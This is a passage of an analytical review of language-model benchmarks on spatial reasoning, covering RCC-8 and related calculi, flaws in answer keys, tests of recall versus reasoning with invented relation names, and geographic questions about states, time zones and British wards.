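*QSTRBench*, which Cohn and Blackwell published in May 2026, compares models over a longer period using one set of questions and strict scoring. Across its nine formal systems, GPT-3.5 Turbo from January 2024 answered 6% of the questions exactly right, while GPT-5.2 from December 2025, on its high reasoning setting, answered 92%. Stronger models have come out since, but published RCC-8 scores for them are hard to find, so these results show how models performed a year ago.

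GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, interrupted the rise with a score of 0.22, although GPT-5 before it and GPT-5.2 after it both scored around 0.9 on their default settings. GPT-5.1 probably scored low because it wrote so little, averaging 24 tokens per question against 4,149 for GPT-5 and 1,845 for GPT-5.2. An RCC-8 relation name takes up to three tokens, so 24 is enough for a list of relations and very little else. GPT-5.1 was OpenAI's first model to set its own thinking time for each question, and it apparently did no thinking on these.

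Token counts can be misleading. Grok 4 was one of the best models in the test, yet its log also has about 25 tokens per question, presumably because it leaves out hidden working. But the three GPT-5 models come from one company, and the counts for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 clearly include working, so comparing the three is probably sound.

Comparing GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 on high also gives a rough idea of which questions need long reasoning. GPT-5.1 named 30% of the 7,844 relations in the correct answers to the benchmark's composition questions, and GPT-5.2 named 98%. The difference was much smaller on the neighbourhood questions, where GPT-5.1 named 70% of the correct relations and GPT-5.2 named 86%. GPT-5.1 also added many wrong relations on both types of question. Long reasoning seems to help most with composition, where a model has to check many possible arrangements, and much of the difficulty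 with neighbourhood questions remains.

### What the best models still got wrong

None of the 32 models answered all 80 RCC-8 questions correctly. GPT-5 came close, with 14 errors over three runs, for an overall score of 94%. That score barely reflects its weakness on neighbourhood questions, where it got only 11 of 24 right, compared with 191 of 192 on composition questions.

By Cohn and Blackwell's counts, GPT-5.2 on its high setting made 12 errors on RCC-8 over three runs, slightly better than GPT-5, which they call the best model. Its errors were as uneven as GPT-5's.

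| System | Compositions GPT-5.2 got right | Neighbourhoods GPT-5.2 got right |
|---|---|---|
| RCC-8 | 191 of 192 | 13 of 24 |
| Nine-intersection model | 190 of 192 | 14 of 24 |
| RCC-22 | at least 1,153 of 1,452 | 11 of 66 |

Earlier models had trouble with converses, but 25 of the 33 model configurations in the benchmark got every RCC-8 converse right. Converses may still take more reasoning. GPT-5.2 on high used an average of 1,053 reasoning tokens on RCC-8 questions that involved TPP and 1,267 on those that involved its converse, TPPi. In RCC-5, it used an average of 304 on questions with "proper part" and 496 on those with its converse. The counts vary so much from question to question that the RCC-8 difference could be chance, but questions with the converse used more tokens in both systems.

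Questions with DC needed only 686 tokens, which Cohn and Blackwell connect with the human preference for DC. The connection is weak because questions with EQ needed even fewer tokens, 132, although people chose EQ only when a relation was followed by its own converse.

### The composition of TPPi and NTPP

GPT-5 made one composition error, on TPPi followed by NTPP, and the published account of that error can't be right.

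In the premises, y is part of x and touches x's edge, and y is also part of z but does not touch z's edge. For example, y could be Saxony, which borders Poland and Czechia, and x could be Germany.

Since y is part of both x and z, x and z overlap, which rules out DC and EC. If z were part of x or equal to it, then y, which lies strictly inside z, would also lie strictly inside x and could not touch x's edge. But y does touch x's edge, as Saxony touches Germany's. This rules out EQ, TPPi and NTPPi, leaving PO, TPP and NTPP.

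Each of the three can happen, as different choices of z show:

- If z is a circle with a radius of 200 kilometres around Dresden, it contains all of Saxony and some of Czechia but not Munich. Germany is PO to it.
- If z is the European Union, Saxony is clear of its edge, but Germany touches that edge at the Swiss border. Germany is a TPP of it.
- If z is a circle with a radius of 1,000 kilometres around Dresden, all of Germany lies well inside it. Germany is an NTPP of it.

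The composition is therefore {PO, TPP, NTPP}, which matches the published table in Cohn. According to Cohn and Blackwell, GPT-5's answer to this question "was missing the TPPi relation". But TPPi does not belong in the answer, so a reply that left out only TPPi would be correct. They may have misprinted either the missing relation or the composition; TPPi followed by TPP, for instance, does allow TPPi. The description doesn't affect GPT-5's score, but understanding its one mistake requires reading the reply itself.

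### Why GPT-5.2 leaves out equality

GPT-5.2 on high listed only EC, TPP and TPPi as neighbours of PO in every RCC-8 run, and it also left out EQ in every RCC-5 run.

The link from PO to EQ is easy to overlook because many changes pass through another relation first. If one region grows until it covers another, the two go from PO to a part-whole relation, and reach EQ only if the other region then grows to match. They can go directly from PO to EQ, as the two sliding discs do, only if each region comes to cover the other at the same moment. PO holds until they coincide, and EQ may hold for that instant only. The prompt calls for every relation that could come next "without any other relation needing to hold in between", so one such route is enough to include EQ.

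Another possible explanation is that GPT-5.2 answered an RCC-8 question with something it had learned about the rival nine-intersection model. By topological distance in that model, "overlap" is furthest from "equal" and closest to "meet", "covers" and "coveredBy". The last three correspond to EC, TPPi and TPP in RCC-8, which are exactly the relations that GPT-5.2 gave for PO.

The match is suggestive, but the rest of GPT-5.2's answers don't settle the matter. In one of the three runs it gave the correct neighbours of EQ, which include PO. Its answers in that run therefore implied that EQ can turn directly into PO but PO can't turn directly into EQ. A model that was simply reproducing the network of the nine-intersection model would have left out the link both times. The inconsistency looks more like ChatGPT-4's problem in 2023, when it answered each question separately without accounting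 for the fact that a change can run backwards. It is more understandable in GPT-5.2's case, because Cohn and Blackwell asked every question in a new conversation.

GPT-5 also had difficulty with equality (EQ). In nine of its 13 neighbourhood errors, it either left EQ out or wrongly included it. Most models made at least one error on compositions with an identity relation across the benchmark's nine systems, although Cohn had left such compositions out in 2023 as trivial. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2 got them all right.

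### The nine-intersection questions and their answer key

The nine-intersection model has a composition table equivalent to that of RCC-8, so a language model that understood both systems should do equally well on them. GPT-5.2 on high got 228 of 240 answers right in each, but it made different mistakes. It got "meet" followed by "covers" wrong once and "covers" followed by "overlap" wrong once, while it answered the RCC-8 versions of both questions correctly every time.

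Many other models did worse with the matrices. Only nine of the 33 configurations got every converse right, compared with 25 for RCC-8, and models did worse on converse questions here than in any other system in the benchmark. Cohn and Blackwell suggest that converses are harder to recognize in a table of empty and non-empty intersections. A reader of the RCC-8 definitions can see at once that "x is part of y" and "y is part of x" are converses, whereas finding a converse in the matrices requires swapping rows and columns.

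GPT-5.2 got ten of the neighbourhood questions wrong, which surprised Cohn and Blackwell because the questions require only comparing matrices, not spatial imagination. But these results are harder to accept, because the answer key does not follow the prompt's definition, the *least* non-zero distance.

| Relation | Closest under the prompt's definition | Answer key | GPT-5.2, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
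| meet | disjoint (distance 1) | disjoint, overlap | disjoint each time |
| coveredBy | inside (distance 1) | inside, overlap, equal | inside each time |
| covers | contains (distance 1) | contains, overlap, equal | wrong each time by the key |

The definition and the key agree for the other five relations. The three in the table, where they differ, are also the only ones that GPT-5.2 got wrong in every run. On "meet" and "coveredBy", its answers followed the prompt exactly. They very likely did on "covers" too, since it is the inverse of "coveredBy".

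The answer key probably comes from a diagram. Cohn and Blackwell took the neighbourhoods from the literature, where undirected lines join related pairs. But closeness in this sense depends on which relation you start from. "Meet" is among the relations closest to "overlap", while the relation closest to "meet" is "disjoint", so a line between "meet" and "overlap" is correct only when read from "overlap" to "meet".

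Correcting the answer key for "meet" and "coveredBy" would remove six of GPT-5.2's 12 errors on the nine-intersection model. If its answer on "covers" was also the literal one, correcting that too would bring the total removed to nine and raise its neighbourhood score from 14 to 23 out of 24. Comparing matrices would then turn out to be much easier for the model than imagining continuous motion in RCC-8, as Cohn and Blackwell had expected. It would also mean that, under the original key, a model that ignored the prompt and remembered the diagram got more credit than one that followed the instructions.

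### Coarser and finer versions of the calculus

RCC-5 merges DC with EC, and TPP with NTPP, so that only overlap and parthood matter. On average, models did better on RCC-5 than on RCC-8, but only o3 answered all 35 questions correctly. Some failures were elementary. When asked what follows if x is a proper part of y and y is a proper part of z, GPT-4o said that x is a proper part of z or equal to it. Equality is impossible because x lies within y, which leaves out part of z.

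Ignoring region boundaries barely helped GPT-5.2 on high. Its accuracy also did not improve when Cohn and Blackwell converted its RCC-8 answers to RCC-5, which merges relations such as DC and EC. Its remaining errors were therefore not mainly due to confusion about whether regions touch.

RCC-22 is more detailed than RCC-8. It keeps six of the RCC-8 relations and splits each of the other two, DC and EC, into eight, based on the regions' convex hulls. A region's convex hull is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around it. In RCC-8, the relation between the Gambia and Senegal is EC. RCC-22 also specifies that the Gambia lies inside Senegal's hull, because Senegal surrounds it except at the coast, and that Senegal lies partly inside the Gambia's hull, because the Gambia is a narrow strip that follows the bends of a river.

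RCC-22 was the hardest system in the benchmark. The best model on it, Grok 4, got only 415 of the 528 questions right. The number of relations can't be the main reason, because GPT-5.2 did much better on INDU, which has 25. Much less has been written about RCC-22, and nobody had published its conceptual neighbourhood until Cohn and Blackwell worked it out with a short program for this benchmark. Those answers could not have been in a model's training data, and GPT-5.2 got only 11 of 66 right, nearly all on relations that RCC-22 shares with RCC-8.

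The length of the names may add to the difficulty, since DC and EC are one token each but the name of a single RCC-22 relation can take nine. GPT-5.2 answered 11 times with an RCC-8 name that doesn't exist in RCC-22, perhaps because RCC-8 is more familiar. Its accuracy improved when Cohn and Blackwell converted its RCC-22 answers to RCC-8, so some of its wrong answers had the contact between regions right and the hulls wrong.

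Many of GPT-5.2's composition errors were also very regular. In one group of 12 questions, the first two regions lie entirely outside each other's hulls, and the third region reaches further into the second's hull than the second reaches into the third's. GPT-5.2 got all 12 wrong in every run, as well as the 12 mirror-image questions, which describe the same situations starting from the third region. These 24 questions account for about a quarter of its RCC-22 composition errors.

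Guessing would not produce this pattern. The model seems to have a mistaken idea of how hulls limit one another, which it applies consistently in both directions. The answer key may also be wrong. Cohn and Blackwell describe their benchmark as correct by construction, and they took the RCC-22 compositions from an existing reasoner's table for a closely related system. After the nine-intersection questions, though, it would be sensible to work through a few of these 24 cells by hand before attributing the errors to the model.

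## Whether models reason from definitions or recall what they have read

Researchers rename the relations to find out whether a model derives its RCC-8 answers or recalls them. The argument behind this test has two premises:

1. A model that works from the definitions in the prompt should score the same whatever names the relations have.
2. Models score lower when the relations have invented names.

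Neither premise holds in general. If both did, the models would not be working from the definitions alone, and the obvious alternative would be that the familiar names helped them recall published answers.

### Scores with invented names

In 2023, Cohn put an X in front of every relation's name and removed the sentence that identified the calculus as RCC-8. ChatGPT-4's share of correct yes-or-no decisions fell from 71.9% to 67.1%. Each figure comes from a single conversation, and Cohn could not tell whether the changes or chance had caused the difference. When asked for its preferred relation, ChatGPT-4 did better with the altered names. It matched the overall human preference for 24 of the 49 pairs, up from 20, and Cohn counted three impossible choices, down from seven.

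"XDC" is a thin disguise. In 2024, Cohn and Blackwell had ChatGPT make up eight words, and they asked each question 30 times. (They later found that one of the words, "fablon", was the name of a sticky-backed material.) These are the average Jaccard scores:

| Model | Composition, standard names | Composition, invented names | Neighbourhoods, standard names | Neighbourhoods, invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
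| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Random guessing | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Eleven of the twelve scores fell, although Gemini's drop on composition is small enough to be chance. Cohn and Blackwell took the drops on neighbourhoods as a sign that every model except Claude was more of a "parrot" than a reasoner. But they also suspected that the literature rarely, if ever, lists the RCC-8 neighbours in words, since it usually shows them in a diagram. If so, the models had very little text to recall on neighbourhoods, the task with the largest average drop.

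A year later, Gardelakos and colleagues found that the change barely affected the best model, o3, which scored 99.57% on the RCC-8 compositions with standard names and 99.41% with invented ones. Over three runs of 64 questions, that difference is about a third of one answer. Grok 3 mini rose slightly, from 98.21% to 98.68%, while DeepSeek R1 fell from 97.25% to 93.71%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher with invented names, but only because it gave empty replies to some questions with standard names.

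### What renaming removes and what it leaves

Even someone reasoning carefully from the definitions would probably make more mistakes with invented names, because the standard names are useful reminders. The visible link between "TPPi" and "TPP" is lost when they are called "dregly" and "zorpin". The 2024 prompt also defined TPPi(x, y) only as "the same as TPP(y,x)", so with invented names, a reader who looked up "dregly" had to look up "zorpin" as well and then reverse the regions.

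Equal scores don't prove that a model derived its answers, either. For their 2026 benchmark, Cohn and Blackwell replaced the relation names with seven-letter words generated from the letter patterns of *Pride and Prejudice*, such as "asharge" for DC and "delizzy" for NTPP. But the prompt still defined "asharge" in plain English as the relation between two disconnected regions whose boundaries don't meet. A model that knows RCC-8 could recognise the relation from this description, recall the published answer and translate it into the new vocabulary. Gardelakos and colleagues similarly suggested that o3's score held steady because the model had been trained on RCC-8.

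### Compass relations between regions

Invented names reduced performance far more when Gardelakos and colleagues tested compass relations between regions. In their calculus, extending the sides of the smallest upright rectangle around a region divides the map into nine tiles: the rectangle itself, called B, and eight compass tiles around it. Region x is N of region z if x lies wholly in the tile directly above z's rectangle. The prompt expressed these definitions as inequalities between the regions' lowest and highest coordinates.

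| Model | Standard names, with definitions | Invented names, with definitions | No definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.66% | 62.56% | 21.27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.83% | 86.14% | 21.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.4% | 30.25% | 19.9% |
| Grok 3 mini | 89.13% | 68.00% | 16.6% |

The definitions with invented names were good enough to work from. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 92% with them in two of its three runs, and its average is lower only because the other run scored 74%.

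Recall of published answers is a poor explanation for o3's drop to 62.56%. The model did worst when it had the standard names without definitions, and it should have done well there if it had known the composition table by those names. The names more likely helped o3 use the definitions. "NW" visibly combines "N" and "W", whereas with nine unrelated words a model has to go back to the inequalities every time.

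Gardelakos and colleagues concluded from the scores without definitions that the models had no prior knowledge of this calculus. Without definitions, though, the question is also under-specified, because several systems share the name "cardinal direction calculus". For example, if x is W of y and y is N of z, then x must be NW of z when all three are points. When they are regions, z could be a country with a long north coast, y an island off the eastern end of that coast, and x another island to the west of y. Then x may be directly N of z, so the correct answer is {N, NW}. Even with the region definitions in the prompt, o3 once answered this question with NW alone, as if the regions were points.

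But confusing the two systems would not lower the score to 21%. If B means "in the same place", the correct answers for points match the region key exactly in 49 of the 81 cells. They contain half of the correct set in another 28 cells and a quarter of it in the remaining four. The average Jaccard score would be 79%, or 64% if questions that mention B earned no credit. Random sets of relations would average about 23%, so none of the four models beat guessing.

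The models also made opposite kinds of mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly included NE 110 times, while Grok 3 mini included S in only 6 of the 75 answers where it belonged. Yet three of the four models scored perfectly on the same four cells. One of these was SE followed by NW, where all nine relations are possible. Gardelakos and colleagues presumed that this was chance, but a random set would match that answer only once in 511 tries. All four cells also have the same answer whether the directions relate points or regions, so the models were probably using the everyday meaning of the directions there. The 21% score is therefore weak evidence of what o3 knows. The unclear question probably contributed to that score, and the format of the prompt or the grading may have too.

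### Four ways of describing RCC-8 to o1

An extended version of the 2026 benchmark, *QSTRBenchExtended*, has 14,372 questions that vary how the prompt describes each calculus. Cohn and Blackwell could afford to run it only on o1, and only with funding from Microsoft. They asked the 80 RCC-8 questions three times in each form and scored the answers strictly. Most forms made little difference, including invented names with definitions in prose. Four of the conditions help to separate recall from reasoning:

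| Condition | "RCC-8" in the prompt | Relation names | Definitions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No definitions | yes | standard | none | 0.81 |
| Swapped names | no | standard, but exchanged | prose | 0.80 |
| LaTeX | yes | standard | formulas | 0.65 |
| Diagrams with nonsense names | no | invented | rows of letters | 0.53 |

The prompt without definitions tests what o1 had learned about RCC-8 in training. It names the calculus and states that exactly one of eight relations holds between any two regions, but it doesn't explain the relations. The score of 0.81 shows that o1 had learned a lot, but not whether it recalled the answers or worked them out from recalled definitions.

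Swapping the relation names makes the definitions in the prompt conflict with the published ones. EQ trades meanings with EC, DC with PO, TPP with NTPPi, and TPPi with NTPP, so "PO(x,y)" now means that x and y are disconnected. A model that ignored the new definitions and gave the published answers would get ten of the 80 questions right, a score of 0.125. It would get all eight converses right, because this exchange preserves them, but only two of the 64 compositions and none of the neighbourhoods. Since o1 scored 0.80, it must have used the definitions in the prompt, although it could still have translated the relations into the familiar ones and then recalled the published answers.

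LaTeX is the markup language in which mathematicians type formulas. The formulas in that prompt were correct, yet they lowered o1's score by 16 points. The prompt also included the name RCC-8 and the standard relation names, so o1 could have ignored the formulas and done about as well as it did without definitions. The same formulas typed with ordinary symbols such as ∀ and ∃ made little difference, so formal logic itself was not the difficulty. Cohn and Blackwell suggest that the markup obscures the concepts and is rarer in training data. Whatever the reason, the drop came from the notation and not from a lack of anything to recall, since o1 had the same names to go by as in the first condition.

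The prompt with letter diagrams and nonsense names gives o1 the least to recognise, and its score there fell to 0.53. Either change alone had little effect, probably because o1 could still identify the relations from their standard names or prose definitions. Cohn and Blackwell know of no papers that describe RCC-8 in this way, so this score is the best available estimate of how well o1 works from the prompt alone. Random answers would score below 0.02, so o1 was still doing a good deal of reasoning.

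The diagrams are also flawed because they are one-dimensional. If two one-piece regions on a line both touch a third from outside, they either lie on opposite sides of it or share an end, so they can't touch each other from outside. In two dimensions they can, as when Austria and Switzerland border each other and both border Germany. A model that took the diagrams literally would therefore give the wrong answer for EC followed by EC, and would miss a relation when composing EC with PO in either order. But these are only three of the 80 questions, so they account for less than four points of the drop.

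### Tokens and unfamiliar words

The effect of names may also come from how they split into tokens. A model that must build a name such as NTPP from three tokens can misspell it even if it has selected the right relation. In Cohn and Blackwell's tests, o4-mini answered "TPPPi" once and "NTPPPi" once, and Kimi K2 answered "TTPi". On RCC-8 questions, ten of the 33 model configurations sometimes gave invalid names or ignored the instructions.

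Tokenisation might also explain the odd result that o1 did best on RCC-22 when the relations had nonsense names. The standard names can be as long as "P-INSIDE_P-INSIDEi_DC", while the nonsense names have seven letters, so the model probably did better because the shorter names were easier to write. Cohn and Blackwell suggest instead that the unfamiliar names forced the model to reason because it had nothing to recall.

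Unfamiliar tokens don't always hurt performance, though. In *DecompSR*, McPheat, Kaur and colleagues (2025) tested models on short stories in which each sentence gives the direction from one object to another. When they changed the objects' labels from symbols to people's names, British cities or nonsense words, GPT-4o and o4-mini did about as well as before. Replacing the direction words with nonsense had a much larger effect. The prompt explained the new words only through five example stories in nonsense, each followed by an equivalent story in English.

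| Sentences to combine | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, nonsense | o4-mini, English | o4-mini, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

McPheat and colleagues treat this as a test of whether a model can use new words systematically. The largest drop for both models came with a single sentence, where there is nothing to combine and the model only has to know what the new word means. Much of the drop therefore comes from having to learn a vocabulary from five examples, and the results don't show that models would fail to reason with new words once they understood them. The RCC-8 tests avoid this difficulty by defining every invented name.

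### Leaked questions

A model might also have seen the test itself. Cohn and Blackwell warned in 2024 that companies can keep users' conversations for training, which would make it hard to tell whether a later model had improved or had learned from the test questions. They never told the models whether an answer was right. They also encrypted their published data and put the password in an accompanying file, so that programs collecting training text would not pick up the questions and answers.

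Encryption protects the exact questions, but the RCC-8 composition table has been public for decades. Leaked questions with the standard names wouldn't directly explain why o1 did about as well with newly generated names. The clearest protection against recall is to ask for an answer that nobody has published. The neighbourhoods of RCC-22 were unpublished until May 2026, when Cohn and Blackwell's paper printed the full list. GPT-5.2 did very badly on them, but a model trained after the paper appeared could have read the list.

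### Parrots and generalisation

The phrase "stochastic parrot", from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, describes a language model as a system that strings words together according to patterns in its training data, without reference to their meaning. Cohn and Blackwell leaned towards this view in 2024, when they wrote that models "cannot reason well about spatial information from first principles". By 2026, they had concluded from their results with o1 that models can generalise and use both their training data and the prompt.

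o1 cannot simply have been repeating published answers, because doing so would have scored 0.125 once the names were swapped. But names still influenced how it worked. Cohn and Blackwell found that o1 made different mistakes when the names were symbols, English words or nonsense words, even when its average scores were similar. A model that relied only on the definitions should make much the same mistakes whatever the names, apart from random variation. The evidence best fits a model that uses the definitions but also relies on whatever it recognises.

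Factors other than recall and definitions also limit a model. Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert (2025), in *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners*, put the whole RCC-8 composition table in the prompt, so models did not have to recall or derive it. Each newly generated problem lists relations between pairs of regions, and the model must find the relation between two regions connected by one or more paths of these relations. A single path may leave several possibilities. If one path allows {DC, EC} and another allows {EC, PO}, only EC fits both.

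OpenAI's o3-mini solved 90% of these problems when there was one path of nine steps, 48% when there were two such paths, and 30% when there were three. Random guessing would score 12.5%. Each figure comes from only 50 problems, but the drop is far too large to be chance. Even the 90% may overstate the model's ability, because some paths consist of EQ and at most one other relation, and the answer can then be found without the table. Khalid and colleagues conclude that reasoning models carry out only a shallow version of the full procedure, which requires tracking several sets of possibilities and narrowing them down together.

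## Relations between real places known only by name

A question about named places tests knowledge of both where the places are and what the relation words mean. Answering "How is Illinois spatially related to the Central Time Zone?" requires knowing that all of Illinois is on Central Time and that part of neighboring Indiana is on Eastern Time, so Illinois touches the edge of its zone. It also requires knowing which word the test uses for that relation.

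A study can separate a model's knowledge of geography from its understanding of relation words by supplying one of them. Xie and colleagues added definitions of the relation words to the prompt and checked whether scores rose. *MultiGlobeQA* (Böckling, Nosova and colleagues, 2026) supplied the geography instead, repeating its questions with the relevant entries from a geographic database in the prompt. *UrbanGeoEval* (Bao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used separate sets of questions, one on what models remember about cities and one that provides the geography and tests only the reasoning. A simpler check is to read the model's explanation. If the model states that Illinois touches the edge of its zone and then picks the wrong label, the error is in choosing the label rather than in the geography.

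### States and time zones

Xie and colleagues chose American states and time zones because training text covers both extensively, though it probably seldom states the exact topological relation between a given state and a given zone. They computed the correct answers by overlaying the outlines, then drew 20 questions at random for each of the eight RCC-8 relations, 160 in all. The model had to pick one of eight everyday labels and explain its choice. "Within" stood for NTPP and "covered by" for TPP, while "contains" and "covers" stood for their respective converses.

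Some questions involved constructed regions. One was how Missouri relates to the part of Missouri in the combined Mountain and Central time zones. All of Missouri is on Central Time, so that part is the whole state and the answer is "equals".

Each model answered with three different prompts. The first only listed the labels, and the second defined them. The third also guided the model through four steps, such as working out how the two boundaries interact before choosing a label. Random guessing would score 12.5%.

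| Model | Labels only | With definitions | With definitions and steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 66.88% | 79.38% | 88.13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.50% | 85.63% | 81.76% |
| o3-mini | 66.25% | 75.63% | 81.88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.00% | 60.63% | 62.50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.50% | 46.88% | 51.88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.25% | 46.88% | 50.63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.38% | 35.00% | 39.38% |
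| DeepSeek-Chat | 27.50% | 21.88% | 25.63% |

(No whole number of correct answers out of 160 gives 81.76%, but 130 out of 159 does, so one of Gemini's replies probably went missing.)

With definitions, the top three models each answered 15 to 21 more questions correctly. Of the other five, GPT-4.1 gained one correct answer and the rest lost between one and nine. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the guided steps added than with definitions alone. GPT-4.1's total rise, from 46.25% to 50.63%, was seven questions, which could easily be chance if its answers vary between runs. DeepSeek-Reasoner's rise of 34 questions is much too large to explain that way.

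### "Within" and "covered by"

With the first prompt, which gave no definitions, the models did worst on "covered by" and "covers", which they often replaced with "within" and "contains". By the test's answer key, Iowa is within the Central Time Zone because its neighbours also keep Central Time along its whole border. Illinois is only covered by the zone, because part of its border is also the zone's edge. Few English speakers would make that distinction, and the "within" function in mapping software doesn't make it either. Models given the first prompt were therefore marked wrong for an answer that a geographic database would return as true.

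This difference in word meanings could explain a large part of the errors. A model with perfect geographic knowledge that used "within" and "contains" in the looser sense would get all 40 questions on "covered by" and "covers" wrong, and score 75%. No model scored above 75% without definitions, but three did with them. The explanation is incomplete, since o3-mini got 15 of the 20 "covers" questions right without definitions.

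The size of the errors also suggests that the stronger models mostly confused similar relations. DeepSeek-Reasoner, o3-mini and the two Gemini models gave 502 wrong answers over the three prompts, which were a total of 506 steps from the correct relations. At least 498 of those answers were therefore only one step off, as "within" is from "covered by". DeepSeek-Chat's wrong answers were nearly two steps off on average. Xie and colleagues concluded that models lack geometric consistency, partly because some wrong answers were far from the truth, such as "overlaps" for two regions that don't touch, but their published averages show that this was a problem of the weaker models.

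Wording can't explain all the errors, though. Even when the prompt included the definitions, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half the questions wrong and DeepSeek-Chat got 125 of the 160 wrong. Xie and colleagues also found explanations in which a model correctly stated that a state's boundary touches the zone's boundary, and then answered "within". They classify this as incoherent reasoning, but the answer is sensible unless the prompt defined "within" to exclude contact, and they don't say which prompt produced these replies.

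Combined regions caused a different kind of error, which had little to do with vocabulary. Four counties in western Kansas keep Mountain Time and the rest of the state keeps Central Time, so Kansas overlaps each zone. If the two zones are combined into one region, Kansas lies well inside it, and the correct label is "within". Xie and colleagues report that models often reasoned about each zone separately instead of merging them, which for Kansas would lead to "overlaps".

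### A fall from 75% to 35% on twenty questions

Definitions lowered o3-mini's accuracy on "covers" from 75% to 35%, or from 15 correct answers out of 20 to 7. Xie and colleagues suggest that the formal definition conflicted with what the model had learned from everyday language.

With a sample of only 20, the 95% intervals for the model's underlying accuracy are wide, from about 53% to 89% with 15 right and from 18% to 57% with 7 right. The two intervals overlap slightly.

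Both prompts used the same questions, so it is better to count the answers that changed, but Xie and colleagues give only the totals. If eight answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. But the totals would be the same if 13 went from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time.

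They also chose their example from 64 combinations of model and relation, and with that many, one fall of this size could well happen by chance. Their paper doesn't give the wording of the definitions, so an awkward definition of "covers" is another possible cause. With definitions, o3-mini answered 23 more questions correctly on the other seven relations, which is better evidence about the effect of definitions than the eight it lost on "covers".

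### Whether the limit is inherent

Xie and colleagues' own table is good evidence against their much stronger final claim, that a model's spatial reasoning "is fundamentally limited by its general-purpose architecture". DeepSeek-Chat and DeepSeek-Reasoner are general-purpose language models from the same company, and the paper explains that the reasoning model differs in its extra training, not in its initial training text. With the same definitions and guided steps, DeepSeek-Chat scored 25.63% and DeepSeek-Reasoner 88.13%. An architectural limit should have kept both scores low.

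GPT-5's high scores on RCC-8 in Cohn and Blackwell's tests suggest the same, although those questions required no geography. The results do fit a more modest conclusion, that in 2025 models without much step-by-step training were poor at applying a definition to places they knew about, even when given the definition.

### British wards

States and time zones are very well documented. *GeoBenchmark* (Abayomi-Alli, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about more obscure places, 809 of the wards, or electoral districts, that make up Britain's metropolitan boroughs. Few people outside a ward could find it on a map. The wards' outlines come from Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency, through YAGO2geo, a public knowledge base that links named places to their shapes.

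The researchers derived all three families of relations from the outlines. They classed the direction between the centres of two wards as north, east, south or west, each covering a quarter of the compass. For distance, "near" meant up to 5 kilometres, "close" up to 25, "far" up to 80 and "distant" anything farther. "Borders" and "within" followed the definitions of the mapping standard. A typical question is "Is Dodworth east of Stockbridge?", and harder ones combine two or three relations. There are 26,252 yes-or-no questions and 13,126 with three options.

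The researchers tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which had to answer at once, without any working.

| Relations in the question | Llama, yes or no | Mistral, yes or no | Llama, three options | Mistral, three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 53.5% | 55.2% | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| Two | 56.2% | 54.9% | 55.0% | 45.6% |
| Three | 54.5% | 54.8% | 61.2% | 51.5% |
| All questions | 55.1% | 55.0% | 49.9% | 43.0% |
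| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Llama and Mistral scored only five points above chance on yes-or-no questions. They did best on "within", at 73.8% for Llama and 68.5% for Mistral. Both scored below 50% on "borders" and close to 50% on most of the compass directions.

Much of this seems to come from a bias towards particular answers. Llama answered "no" to three quarters of the yes-or-no questions, and both models chose the first of three options more than half the time. The researchers also paired each question with a contrary version, so that the correct answer was "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Llama answered both correctly in 14.5% of the pairs and Mistral in 21.0%, whereas random guessing would average 25%. A model that favours one answer regardless of the question will usually get one question in each pair right, but seldom both.

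The paper's abstract reports accuracy below 35% on three-relation questions, and the discussion describes a steady decline as relations are added. The published table has no such figures. With three options, accuracy rises with the number of relations, by 20 points for Llama.

The wrong options probably explain the rise. According to the paper, one wrong option in each single-relation question was "another subject with the same relation to the same object". Taken literally, this means that if a question asks which ward is north of Dodworth, two of the three options are north of Dodworth. Even a model that knew the location of every ward would have to guess between those two, and would average 50%. Llama scored 40.7% on questions with an option of this kind, the same as its score on single-relation questions, and 55.6% on questions with easier wrong options. The scores are therefore very weak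 evidence about whether models can combine relations.

Everyday words for direction and distance cause trouble here too. If one ward lies at a bearing of 50 degrees from another, roughly north-east, the answer key accepts "east" and rejects "north", though most people would accept both. The key also counts a ward 24 kilometres away as "close" but one 26 kilometres away as "far". *GeoBenchmark* grades these thresholds because they vary. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026), which also uses metropolitan wards, keeps only "close" and "far" and adds a negated form of every relation to make contradictions easier to spot.

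The simplest reading of *GeoBenchmark* is that two small models had little information about where these wards are. The results can't show whether the models could interpret "north", because they would need the wards' locations to demonstrate it.

Bigger models do better on named places, as one would expect. Ferreira Rodrigues, Radouane and colleagues (2026), in *GeoBenchLLM*, put 181 yes-or-no questions about the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Greece to a range of open models. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 51%. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, two open models from OpenAI, scored 77% and 73%. The same pair differed much more on 87 questions that asked for coordinates, where the smaller model got 48% right and the larger 72%. The larger one could evidently recall more positions, but it did no better at judging statements about places. (Its deficit of four points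 is about seven questions, which means little.)

### San Diego and Reno

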